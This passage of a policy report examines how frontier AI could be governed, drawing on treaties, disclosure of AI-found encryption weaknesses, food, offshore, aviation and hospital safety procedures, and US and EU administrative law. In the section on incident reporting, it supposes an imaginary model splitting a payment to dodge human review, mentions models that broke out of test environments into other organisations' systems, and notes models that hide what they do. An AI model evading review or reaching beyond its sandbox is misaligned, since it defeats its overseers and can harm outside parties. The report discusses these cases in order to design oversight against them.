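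An AI treaty would also need definitions that governments could change quickly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how a 1967 treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit, so they didn't break the rule. The two sides didn't agree on a better definition until 1979. Developers could get around a treaty limit of 10²⁶ training operations much faster than that, as the Claude models below California's threshold suggest.

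### Chinese and open models in American proposals

Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body would eventually test every frontier model offered in the United States, including Chinese and open ones. TechCentral, a South African news site, objects that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The obvious answer is that developers who refused would lose American customers, a penalty similar to the ozone treaty's trade limits. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, argues in the same article that bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because non-compliance had real consequences.

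A market ban would work fairly well against a Chinese company that sells access to a hosted model. It would be much weaker against open weights, because Americans could still download them from abroad. It also wouldn't protect anyone from an attacker outside the United States.

Other American measures try to keep Chinese models out of government without testing them. The No Adversarial AI Act would bar models linked to foreign adversaries from federal agencies, and the Commerce Department and the Navy have already blocked the Chinese company DeepSeek's models on government devices, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. These measures may protect government data, but they do nothing about dangerous models used elsewhere.

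Dario Amodei proposes that the United States and its democratic allies coordinate on AI risk and tighten controls on chip exports. Yao Xu and Guo Borui, in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), see this as an attempt to align Anthropic with American strategy against China, and note that Anthropic still lost its foreign customers for Fable 5 when the government ordered it to cut them off. Their reading is rather political, but the plan does differ importantly from the ozone treaty, which let any country escape its trade limits by accepting the same rules as everyone else. China has no obvious way to join a coalition of democracies.

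Even allies may not cooperate easily. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* identifies three barriers to cooperation between the United States and the EU: American policy is unpredictable, European governments disagree about China, and the United States gives too little weight to its allies' interests.

### Who learned about the encryption weaknesses?

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Banks, hospitals and governments around the world rely on the same few encryption methods, so the same weaknesses could cause failures in almost every country.

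The companies told the American government first. Private talks had been under way since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report by VandeHei (2026). The text that interstice (2026) copied to the forum LessWrong gives more detail. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked them to pause, but it is unclear whether all of them did. The companies' statement seems to confirm that they are still running tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

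Some other companies got advance notice. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had received a briefing but couldn't share the details, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. The NSA and two other agencies warned the public on 2 December, without naming the affected algorithms. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA also gave operators of national security systems a list of steps, such as isolating any system they couldn't fix immediately.

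Some foreign governments knew more about the discovery than others. On 3 December, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called it new and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. EU governments had to reassure the public without reliable information, according to Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*, a Serbian summary of a Politico article. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel expected the important details to arrive late and called that very problematic.

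The companies and the American government decided what to disclose and when. No international procedure set this order. The United States has an internal process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws that its agencies know about, but the joint statement doesn't mention it. A fixed procedure would be valuable here because the NSA protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so it could benefit if other countries were slow to upgrade.

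Under a rule like the WHO's, the American government would have had three days at most to report the discovery, which was serious and unexpected and could affect every country. But governments shouldn't copy the disease rule exactly, because describing a weakness in encryption could help any recipient exploit it, whereas describing an outbreak doesn't spread the disease. Under a better rule, every government would quickly learn what kind of encryption to replace and how urgently, while a few cryptographers from several countries checked the method for breaking it in secret. The NSA already advises operators to list where they use public-key encryption, according to Alliancy's *Washington et Berlin appellent à migrer d'urgence vers un chiffrement*, so a general warning need not reveal much more.

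The secrecy had a reasonable purpose, since it gave defenders time and may have kept the method from spies. But spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption. A government that was told in December instead of August sent four more months of messages that an attacker might eventually read.

Outside review is much easier when a finding doesn't threaten systems in use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. On 30 November the company published papers on a theoretical quantum attack against newer encryption standards. Because the papers were public, an outside group of cryptographers could check the attack, and they soon concluded that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what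 it needs, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

Countries also have different deadlines for replacing vulnerable encryption. The EU aims to protect critical infrastructure by the end of 2030, while Britain's NCSC advises replacing it in priority systems by 1 January 2031 and in the rest by 2035. Germany's cybersecurity agency warns that further advances could require much shorter deadlines. The proposed EU Quantum Act would let the European Commission impose binding deadlines if progress in breaking encryption justified them, according to Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*. This resembles the ozone treaty's adjustable schedule, but it would apply only inside the EU. A German bank that upgraded in 2027 would still have to use the old encryption, or refuse the connection, whenever it dealt with a foreign bank that had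 not upgraded.

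## What happened when procedures were moved from one field to another?

Regulators have often taken a procedure that worked in one field and copied it into another. Four well-documented cases are hazard analysis in food, safety cases, incident reporting and surgical checklists. Each worked better in some places than in others, so we can compare what the copies kept and left out.

### From astronauts' food to chicken and fish

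In the early 1960s, NASA and the food company Pillsbury had to make food that wouldn't poison astronauts on the way to the Moon. They first tested the finished food, destroying one batch after another. Then, according to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*, they adapted a method that engineers used to find weak points in spacecraft. They looked for the points where something harmful could get into the food and controlled it there. The method became known as Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), and fish processors must now use it.

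Tuna shows why this can be better than testing the product. If tuna gets too warm, bacteria in it produce histamine, which makes people ill. Testing every fish would be slow and expensive, so a processor usually checks the boat's records of when the fish died and how soon the crew put it on ice.

American regulators made HACCP compulsory for seafood, meat and poultry in the 1990s. The Department of Agriculture's rule for meat and poultry added a limit on Salmonella, which government laboratories could check. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Criteria and Performance Standards to Control Hazards in Meat and Poultry*, inspectors took 51 samples from a plant that slaughtered young chickens, and the plant passed if no more than 12 contained the bacteria. A few weeks of sampling could therefore usually distinguish a plant with 20% of its chickens contaminated, which had about an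 80% chance of passing, from one with 30% contaminated, which had only about a 20% chance.

The share of contaminated chicken carcasses fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000, according to the NCC Washington Report (2012), an industry newsletter summarising a study by Michael Williams and Eric Ebel of the department's inspection service. They estimated that the fall had prevented about 190,000 illnesses. The newsletter gives this number as the difference between 1995 and 2000, while Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012) gives it as the total for 1996 to 2000. The number comes from a model, and the agency that ran the programme was assessing its own work. Contamination fell by another 13% by 2007, but the estimated effect on illness was no longer statistically significant.

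The number of chicken samples with Salmonella then fell by more than half between 2017 and 2021, but Americans still had about 1.35 million Salmonella infections a year, as they had for two decades (FSIS, *Proposed Regulatory Framework to Reduce Salmonella Illnesses Attributable to Poultry*, 2022). Other foods cause most of these infections, so the total could have hidden a drop in illnesses from poultry. But NACMCF (2023), a committee that advises the government on food microbiology, found that poultry's share of the illnesses hadn't fallen either.

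The likely explanation is that the test showed only whether a sample contained any Salmonella, not how much or which type. Heavily contaminated meat is more likely to make people ill, and three of the more than 2,500 types of Salmonella cause a third of the illnesses. A plant could halve its positive tests by removing types that rarely make people ill. In 2024 the inspection service proposed limits based on the amount and type of Salmonella, but it withdrew the proposal after receiving 7,089 public comments, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

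Enforcement was also weak. According to the National Academies, a 2002 government audit found that most of the plants it examined repeatedly broke their own plans without correcting the problem. Officials sometimes took nine months to send a warning letter. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department couldn't close a plant just for failing the Salmonella test.

The seafood rule copied the written plan but included neither a pathogen limit nor continuous inspection, partly because fish is a harder case. The National Academies' *Scientific Criteria and Performance Standards to Control Hazards in Seafood* explains that most outbreaks from fish come from toxins, and that no single germ accounts for most of the danger. It also concludes that the available data couldn't fully establish whether HACCP had reduced illness from particular foods.

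The plants' compliance is better documented. The University of Maryland's *Seafood Safety Regulations* summarises a study of inspection records from the programme's first four years. The FDA was supposed to inspect every plant annually but did so for only 7%. Inspectors found that 46% of the plants had broken the HACCP rules at least once. Compliance with older hygiene rules improved between 1998 and 2001, while compliance with HACCP stayed flat.

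It is unclear whether more inspections would have helped. According to the Maryland summary, plants more likely to face a HACCP inspection complied less, perhaps because they put their effort into hygiene instead. *Was It Something I Ate?* (Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the study, found that the threat of inspection improved compliance, though the effect was not statistically significant for HACCP. In both versions, inspections worked better for the hygiene rules, which plants already knew.

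### From oil platforms to the Nimrod

In July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case, as the nuclear industry already did. Britain also moved responsibility for offshore safety from its energy department, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. From the early 1990s, a platform couldn't operate unless the Executive had accepted its safety case.

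No British platform has had a disaster on that scale since, but this is weak evidence that the new rules worked. If the old rules would have produced one such disaster every 25 years on average, there was still a 30% chance of seeing none in the next 30 years. Oil and gas leaks are better evidence because they happen more often. Reported leaks fell substantially over the following two decades, although companies changed much else in that time. Companies with safety cases still didn't always maintain their equipment. When the Executive's inspectors visited nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, they found some in poor condition.

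The Ministry of Defence used safety cases for its aircraft too, including the Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, a defence contractor, wrote the first two parts and the ministry's project team did the third. QinetiQ, another company, was the independent adviser.

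A duct carried very hot air close to places where fuel could leak, a danger that increased when engineers modified the Nimrod to refuel in flight. Charles Haddon-Cave's review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft (Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). But the work had become a "documentary rather than analytical exercise" (Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*). The people preparing the safety case could therefore finish it without making the duct any safer.

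The ministry had adopted the safety case without the outside regulator that offshore platform operators had to persuade. It owned and operated the Nimrod, paid for the safety case and decided whether the case was good enough. The ministry later accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including one for a new independent airworthiness authority, according to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement welcoming the decision. One accident can't show how well military safety cases worked in general, but it does show that a long and expensive one can miss the main danger.

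### From pilots to hospitals

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported this to United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

The FAA responded by asking pilots and controllers to report such mistakes. Few did, because the FAA could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which knew a great deal about aircraft and had no power over anyone's licence, took over collecting the reports. NASA's staff remove the names, call the reporter if they need to know more, and send out alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA usually waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation, but not for accidents or crimes. Nobody has isolated the system's effect on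 crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control were all improving at the same time.

Around 2000, official reports in Britain and the United States recommended that hospitals set up similar reporting systems. The National Health Service set up a national system in 2003, and by the late 2010s staff in England were filing about two million reports a year. The number of reports was a poor guide to how much harm was happening. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared American hospitals' internal reports with patients' records and found that staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. The hospitals had changed few practices in response to the reports they did receive.

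Carl Macrae, who had studied airline safety teams, explained the disappointing results in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016). He argued that hospitals copied the reporting form and the database but gave less attention to the work that followed a report. At airlines, a small team picks out the surprising reports, investigates what happened and checks that somebody fixes the problem. Health services tried to collect as many reports as possible and often treated the total as a measure of safety, although a high total may only mean that staff are willing to report.

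### The surgical checklist

Pilots have used checklists since the 1930s. The World Health Organization's version for surgery has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. In a study published in 2009, Haynes and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania, by comparing patients before and after each hospital adopted it.

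In 2014, Urbach and colleagues published a much larger study of surgical checklists in Ontario, Canada, which had told its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. The researchers compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after.

| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
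| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Deaths in the first study fell from about 56 to about 32. The fall was statistically significant, but the study had no comparison hospitals, so something else that changed at the same time could explain part of it. The Ontario changes could easily have been due to chance. The margin of error for the odds of death there ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which rules out anything like the earlier halving but not a modest benefit.

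Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The way the hospitals introduced the checklist may matter more. In the first study, a local leader at each hospital received data on where its surgical teams were falling short and then trained them to use the checklist. In Ontario, hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but nobody independently checked how they used it, and a team can tick all the boxes in a few seconds without anyone speaking. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that many teams probably weren't really using the checklist.

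A later programme in South Carolina supports this explanation. Fourteen hospitals completed a voluntary course on using the checklist, and their death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from about 3.4% to 2.8% between 2010 and 2013. The state's other hospitals had no similar fall. But hospitals that volunteer for a course and finish it may also be better at improving in other ways.

### What separated the successes from the failures

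| Transfer | Quick feedback? | Could someone measure the hazard? | Could someone make people act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACCP in poultry | Yes | Yes, but the test ignored the type and amount of Salmonella | Partly | Contamination fell; illness later stopped falling |
| HACCP in seafood | Rarely | No single measure | Rarely | Effect on illness unknown |
| Offshore safety cases | For leaks, not disasters | Leaks only | Yes | Fewer leaks; disasters too rare to judge |
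| Nimrod safety case | No | No | No outside regulator | Missed a fatal danger |
| Hospital incident reports | Rarely | Not by counting reports | Rarely | Most harm unreported, few changes |
| Checklist in eight hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes, local leaders | Deaths fell by almost half |
| Checklist in Ontario | Little | Yes, but officials tracked use | Partly | No significant change |

Transferred procedures produced better results where people found out quickly whether the procedure was working and someone could make them act on what they found. Staff at a poultry plant had laboratory results within weeks, while nothing comparable tested the Nimrod's safety case until the aircraft caught fire.

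A measure is useful only while it tracks the harm. Salmonella test results tracked illness well at first but poorly later, and Ontario's figures measured a claim about paperwork. A regulator that rewards improvement in a measure should therefore keep checking whether the harm is falling too. The FDA's Jenny Scott told NASA that this is difficult even for food poisoning, because health officials have become better at detecting outbreaks while the industry has become better at preventing them.

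Protecting people who report mistakes matters most when nobody else can detect the mistake. A laboratory can find Salmonella whether or not the plant manager reports it, but only the United crew knew how close they had come to the mountain.

These cases can't show how much each condition contributes, because the cases are few, several conditions usually changed together, and researchers are more likely to study a transfer that succeeded or failed spectacularly. The conditions are more useful as questions to ask before copying a procedure than as a formula for predicting the result.

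### How to choose a precedent for AI

People who look for models for AI regulation have mostly chosen them by intuition. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, tried to be more systematic by scoring American federal agencies on six variables:

- **Intensiveness**: how many words such as "shall" and "must" appear in the agency's regulations.
- **Expertise**: the share of its staff with doctorates.
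- **Enforcement**: its large fines against companies in the S&P 500 share index.
- **Risk assessment**: how often its regulations mention assessing risks.
- **Uncertainty**: how often they mention assessing uncertainty.
- **Tail risk**: how often they mention improbable events with very bad consequences.

They then picked out the agencies in the top 5% overall. The Environmental Protection Agency came first by a wide margin, followed by the Federal Reserve. The list also included some agencies that AI researchers had neglected, such as the office that regulates commercial space launches.

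This is a good way to find cases that nobody had thought of, but none of the variables measures whether an agency prevented harm. An agency could score well with thousands of strict but useless rules. Some scores are also misleading. For example, the fines data understate the FDA's enforcement because the agency usually makes companies stop selling a dangerous product instead of fining them. The researchers discarded the tail-risk variable because they couldn't get valid results, although it may be the one that matters most for frontier AI. They say that their list suggests cases to study and doesn't endorse any agency's approach.

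Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, chose nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation as models, partly because all four have well-developed systems for assessing risk. This choice is a reasonable way to learn what mature systems look like, but it can't show what made them safe, because it leaves out the fields that used the same procedures and failed.

Suppose 90 of 100 industries require written safety plans, and 20 of the 100 become very safe. A researcher who studies only those 20 finds that 18 have plans and concludes that plans make industries safe. But 72 of the other 80 have plans too, which is the same 90%, so the plans made no difference. The researcher could have avoided this mistake by comparing places where the same procedure had different results, as with poultry and seafood.

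### Would adverse-event reporting work for AI?

Several proposals would have AI developers report harmful events, as drug companies and airlines do. State laws and the EU's code already require some reports of serious incidents, mostly to authorities that can fine the developer or refer it to someone who can. A system more like NASA's for aviation would also collect reports of near misses and protect the people who file them.

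Suppose an engineer at a bank notices that Larkspur, the imaginary frontier model from earlier sections, has split one large payment into ten small ones to avoid human review. The bank hasn't lost any money, and the state laws don't require it to tell anyone. Under a NASA-style system, the engineer could send a confidential report to a neutral body, which would remove the names and tell every developer what to look for. A rival could test its own model the next day. Developers could also use the system to warn each other about badly isolated test environments, like those from which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems.

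Feedback could be fast, since a developer can change a hosted model within days and see whether the reports stop. The hazard is harder to measure, because incident counts are misleading without figures on how much people use each model. But this may matter less than it seems if, as Macrae argues, reports are most useful for starting investigations, since one surprising report may be enough to start one.

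The protection for those who report incidents would need some redesign for AI. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, while an AI company fears lawsuits and bad publicity more than a $1 million fine, so keeping the company's name secret would probably matter more than waiving the penalty. As in aviation, the protection shouldn't cover serious harm or deliberate concealment. Otherwise a company could use a confidential report to hide an incident that the law requires it to disclose.

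The weakest point at present is the body that would receive the reports. It needs enough expertise to understand them and no power to punish the people who send them. Britain's AI Security Institute comes fairly close to meeting both requirements. CAISI, the American testing office, also has relevant expertise, but developers might hesitate to report their mistakes to it because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order that took Fable 5 offline.

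The body would also need to limit what it collects. If it had 20 investigators and each case took one of them two weeks, it could finish about 500 cases a year. If it received 200,000 reports a year, it could investigate only one in 400, so its staff would have to be good at spotting the important ones. Developers would probably learn more from a smaller system that collected surprising failures and near misses than from one that required a report of every wrong answer.

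Even a good system would do little about dangers that give no warning or models that hide what they are doing, because nobody would have anything to report. It is better suited to failures that happen on a small scale before they happen on a large one. To check whether the system was working, the body could record after each alert how many developers tested for the problem, how many found it and how long they took to fix it.

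## Should the same procedural rules govern every field?

Food inspectors took hazard analysis from spacecraft engineers, and surgeons took checklists from pilots. Some lawyers go further and want governments to follow one set of procedural rules in every field. They call a rule "trans-substantive" if it applies in the same form whatever the subject. For example, an American lawsuit over a car crash starts with much the same kind of document as one over a price-fixing cartel. An agency that regulated AI would have to follow rules of this kind unless the law exempted it.

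### Two general templates

The leading American example is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which sets default rules for federal agencies. Before an agency makes a binding regulation, it normally has to publish a proposal, let anyone comment on it, and explain the final version. Anyone the regulation harms can usually ask a court to overturn it as "arbitrary" or "capricious". These rules apply whether an agency is regulating chicken, air pollution or bank capital.

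The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) can cover so many fields partly because it is vague. *Rules, Commands, and Principles in the Administrative State* (2021), by the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, describes it as a charter of general principles that courts work out case by case. Judges have decided, for instance, that an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores reasonable alternatives or gives a false reason for its decision. But an agency that changes its policy doesn't usually have to prove the new one is better.

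The EU has a more detailed template for products, Decision 768/2008, which lets lawmakers choose from 16 procedures, called modules, for checking that a product meets the legal requirements. In module A, the manufacturer checks its own product. In module B, an independent testing organisation (a "notified body") examines the design. Other modules add checks on the factory or on each item it makes. A toy maker can use module A if official European standards cover all of the toy's dangers, but otherwise it needs a notified body. From January 2027, a company that makes lifts for servicing cars will always need one.

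The AI Act follows this template for high-risk uses of AI. When its rules on credit scoring take effect in December 2027, a company that sells a scoring system to banks will check the system itself, much as in module A. Some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features will need a notified body to check them.

For models with systemic risk, the Act departs from the template. Developers of these models don't need a notified body, and they answer to the EU's AI Office instead of national inspectors. This is partly because the European Commission designed its 2021 proposal around particular uses of AI, and lawmakers didn't add the category of models with systemic risk until negotiations in 2023.

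The template also fitted these models badly. A module starts from the product's intended use, so a notified body can check whether a lift holds the weight its maker claims, but Larkspur, the imaginary frontier model from earlier sections, has no single intended use. Notified bodies also need agreed standards to test against, and nobody had written any for frontier models. Finally, inspectors in 27 countries would have had to compete for the same few experts.

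The Act still kept some of the template. Once official European standards for these models exist, following them will count as evidence of compliance, as it does with toy standards. Developers also get the same procedural rights as toy makers. Before the Commission restricts Larkspur, it must normally give its reasons, explain how to appeal, and allow the developer at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent.

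### Why use general rules?

According to Suzette Malveaux's Jotwell review of his 2013 article, the legal scholar David Marcus defends general rules because he thinks judges lack the democratic authority, specialist knowledge and coordination to write a good procedure for each subject. A general rule demands less of them. It is also harder to manipulate for political reasons, because a judge who wants to help banks in one case has to make a rule that will apply to everyone else too.

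Dobbins (2019) points out in *Legislative Transsubstantivity* that legislators are also mostly generalists. He adds that general rules limit the risk that unelected interests will capture the procedure that governs their own subject, and that people find familiar rules easier to use.

Special pleading is a serious danger in AI, where a handful of companies employ most of the experts and have proposed rules for their own products. If Congress wrote a procedure for frontier developers alone, few outsiders would understand it well enough to object to a bad clause. A general duty to give reasons has many more defenders, because farmers, banks and hospitals rely on it too.

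General rules can also protect a company that the government dislikes, because under ordinary court review an agency that treats similar cases differently usually has to explain why. When the Commerce Department's order took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

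Marcus accepts some exceptions. He would let judges depart from a general rule to serve a law's purpose better or to correct a flaw in an institution, but he is much more suspicious of departures meant to frustrate a law. This test would justify special arrangements for handling classified AI tests in court. But his argument is mainly about rules that judges make. Congress has more democratic authority than a court and can call experts to testify, so the case against special rules is weaker when Congress writes them.

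### Why fit the rules to the field?

Lev Menand and Noah Rosenblum want to end the "one-size-fits-all" model of American administrative law. In an abstract reproduced in Yale Journal on Regulation's *Ad Law Reading Room*, they argue that the best procedure depends on the activity and on who carries it out. Supplying the economy with the right amount of money, for example, is very different from reducing air pollution or deciding asylum claims. They also say uniform rules make agencies less efficient and add to inequalities of wealth and power.

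Professor Bone gives a more exact reason to vary procedures, which Marcus summarises in a later article, *Substance In and Out of Procedure*. Bone argues that procedure exists mainly to manage the risk of wrong decisions, so the right amount depends on how serious and how likely an error would be, and on what the procedure costs.

Suppose a hearing costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a wrong decision from 10% to 5%. In a dispute over a $20,000 disability payment, the hearing prevents an average loss of $1,000. Stopping Larkspur for 60 days would cost the thousand firms that use it about $164 million. The same hearing on whether to stop it prevents an average loss of $8.2 million if the error would be to stop a safe model.

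The opposite error is to restrict something dangerous too late. If Larkspur has a 1% chance each day of causing a disaster, a 60-day comment period before any restriction leaves a 45% chance that the disaster happens first. A 60-day wait before changing the print size on food labels would do little harm.

Uncertainty is another reason for flexible procedures. *The Uncertain Future of Administrative Law* (Kessler and Sabel, 2021) argues that agencies increasingly face problems to which nobody can assign probabilities, and that both science and law then need continual correction. Agencies have responded by issuing "guidance", which explains how they currently read the law. Guidance doesn't formally bind anyone, and an agency can change it quickly. Kessler and Sabel quote a rough estimate that American agencies produce 20, 40 or even 200 times as many pages of guidance as of regulations.

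Kessler and Sabel favour "measured action", in which each step gives the regulator information for the next. This approach would suit the threshold for reviewing an AI model. A regulator could publish a threshold in January, learn in March that some dangerous models fall below it, and lower it in April.

Agencies can abuse guidance, though. Firms may treat it as binding because they depend on the agency's goodwill, and courts often refuse to review it because it is never formally final. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI creates some of the same pressure, since developers that don't sign it can expect more questions.

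Vermeule argues that some decisions under deep uncertainty are little better than coin flips, so courts should mostly defer to the agency. Kessler and Sabel reply that an agency can usually look for more information, and that a court can ask why it hasn't. They would let courts review guidance early, but judges would focus on whether the agency considered the evidence, answered objections and explained any change in its approach. They cite a 1974 ruling that an official who must decide without factual certainty should say so and identify the considerations that persuaded them.

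This kind of review seems well suited to AI. A regulator may not be able to prove that 10²⁵ training operations is a better threshold than 10²⁶, but it can explain why it chose one and what evidence would lead it to change the threshold.

Caputo (2026) warns in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that procedures tend to accumulate. Courts and Congress struggle to check an expert agency's science, so they require records, reasons and disclosure instead. Each requirement may be sensible, but together they make the agency slower and harder for outsiders to understand. According to the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements were light in 1946 and grew much heavier later.

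Caputo's example is the American limit on fine particles in the air. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change this one number. It processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, although the Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement".

These regulatory procedures don't give everyone an equal say. A construction company that is ready to sue can influence a pollution rule more than the children with asthma who will breathe the air. AI developers would have the same advantage over people their models might harm.

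Caputo's evidence supports having fewer procedures more than it supports having special ones for particular fields, because an agency with its own rules can accumulate procedures too. He hopes that AI tools will help courts, Congress and the public examine technical records, with audits to check the tools. That could greatly reduce the work of review. But if the agency was reviewing AI models, the people checking its work would rely on the same kind of technology whose safety was in dispute.

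### How general rules already bend

The APA already has large exceptions. An agency can skip public comment if it has good cause to find the process "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Military and foreign affairs functions are also exempt from the usual rulemaking process. Donohue (2026) observes in *The National Security Administrative State* that there are far more federal security bodies now than when Congress passed the APA, so these exceptions probably matter more than they once did.

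Officials may also try to widen an exception. In March 2025, the State Department issued a notice that treated trade as a foreign affairs function. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) said the courts would ultimately decide how far the exception reaches.

Procedure under the APA is also much less uniform when an agency decides an individual case, such as a licence application. *Reckoning with Adjudication's Exceptionalism Norm* (Bremer, 2020) describes hundreds of separate procedures for such decisions. If Congress required a licence for Larkspur without specifying a procedure, the APA would therefore determine little about what sort of hearing the developer got.

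Bremer thinks this variety has gone too far. Some programmes lack basic protections, outsiders find it hard to compare them, and agencies don't learn from one another's successes. She would set minimum requirements for every agency and let each one add to them.

Export controls have one of the broadest exemptions from the Administrative Procedure Act. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, a section of the 2018 export control law, exempts export control functions from the act's rules on rulemaking, hearings and court review. The section's two exceptions concern the procedure for imposing penalties.

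The exemption is older than the 2018 law. The 1979 version, preserved in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000), used nearly the same words. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, called the exemption unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it, but Congress kept it. The Conference had accepted that export controls were sensitive, but thought Congress could design court review to limit the burden on foreign policy and national security.

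In June 2026, the exemption let the Commerce Department stop Fable 5 without inviting comments, and it meant Anthropic couldn't use the APA to argue that the order was arbitrary. Losing court review probably mattered more than losing the comment period. Even under the APA, the department might not have needed public comment for an order to one company, and it could have claimed an emergency, but it would have had to defend its reasons to a judge.

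The department had often used such private letters, mostly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national. An exemption is harder to justify when the government closes a service to everyone than when it blocks one sale.

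The order was still subject to other laws. According to Lawfare, companies can argue in court that an export control decision goes beyond what the statute allows. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech made that argument and also claimed that the order violated the APA. The exemption makes the APA claim much harder to win.

The Constitution also requires some procedural fairness. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself, but in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Anthropic could have made a similar argument.

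The export control law may also have required some public comment. The department relied on interim controls for emerging technology, and under the U.S. Code, the government's process for identifying that technology must "include a notice and comment period". Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days before the order, so nobody could have commented on that model. The government might reply that the process covers types of technology rather than individual models, and that it asked for comments on AI in 2018. The department withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so a court had little time to decide.

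### A common core with special tests

One compromise is to require every agency to give reasons, show its evidence, meet deadlines, allow appeals and revise decisions when the facts change. Each field would choose its own tests and triggers and set the length of its deadlines. Bremer's proposal is close to this. The EU did something similar when it changed the tests for frontier models but gave their developers the same right to reasons and a reply that toy makers have.

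*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) suggests deadlines for a new agency that would regulate frontier AI. The agency would review each model for 30 days before release. If somebody later reported a credible and acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency got independent confirmation and published or delivered a written decision within 30 days. A narrow flaw might need only a patch, while a dangerous ability with weak safeguards could justify restricted access.

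Suppose Larkspur is already on sale when a classified government test shows that it can shut down a type of controller used in power stations. The controllers' manufacturer needs 60 days to fix them. The table shows how the general duties might work in this case.

| Duty in every field | Special version for Larkspur |
|---|---|
| Give reasons | A short public summary, and a full explanation for people with security clearances |
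| Show the evidence | Independent testers repeat the test in a secure building |
| Meet time limits | 72 hours for the emergency check and 30 days for the full decision |
| Allow an appeal | A judge reads the classified evidence |
| Revise the decision | The agency tests Larkspur again when its developer adds a safeguard |

The duty to give reasons causes an immediate problem. Naming the controller would help attackers, but if the agency mentions only "critical infrastructure", the developer won't know which requests to block. Engineers with clearances could see the details, but those who know Larkspur best may be foreign nationals without clearances. Rozenshtein made the related point that the June order could have kept some researchers from using the model the government wanted them to fix.

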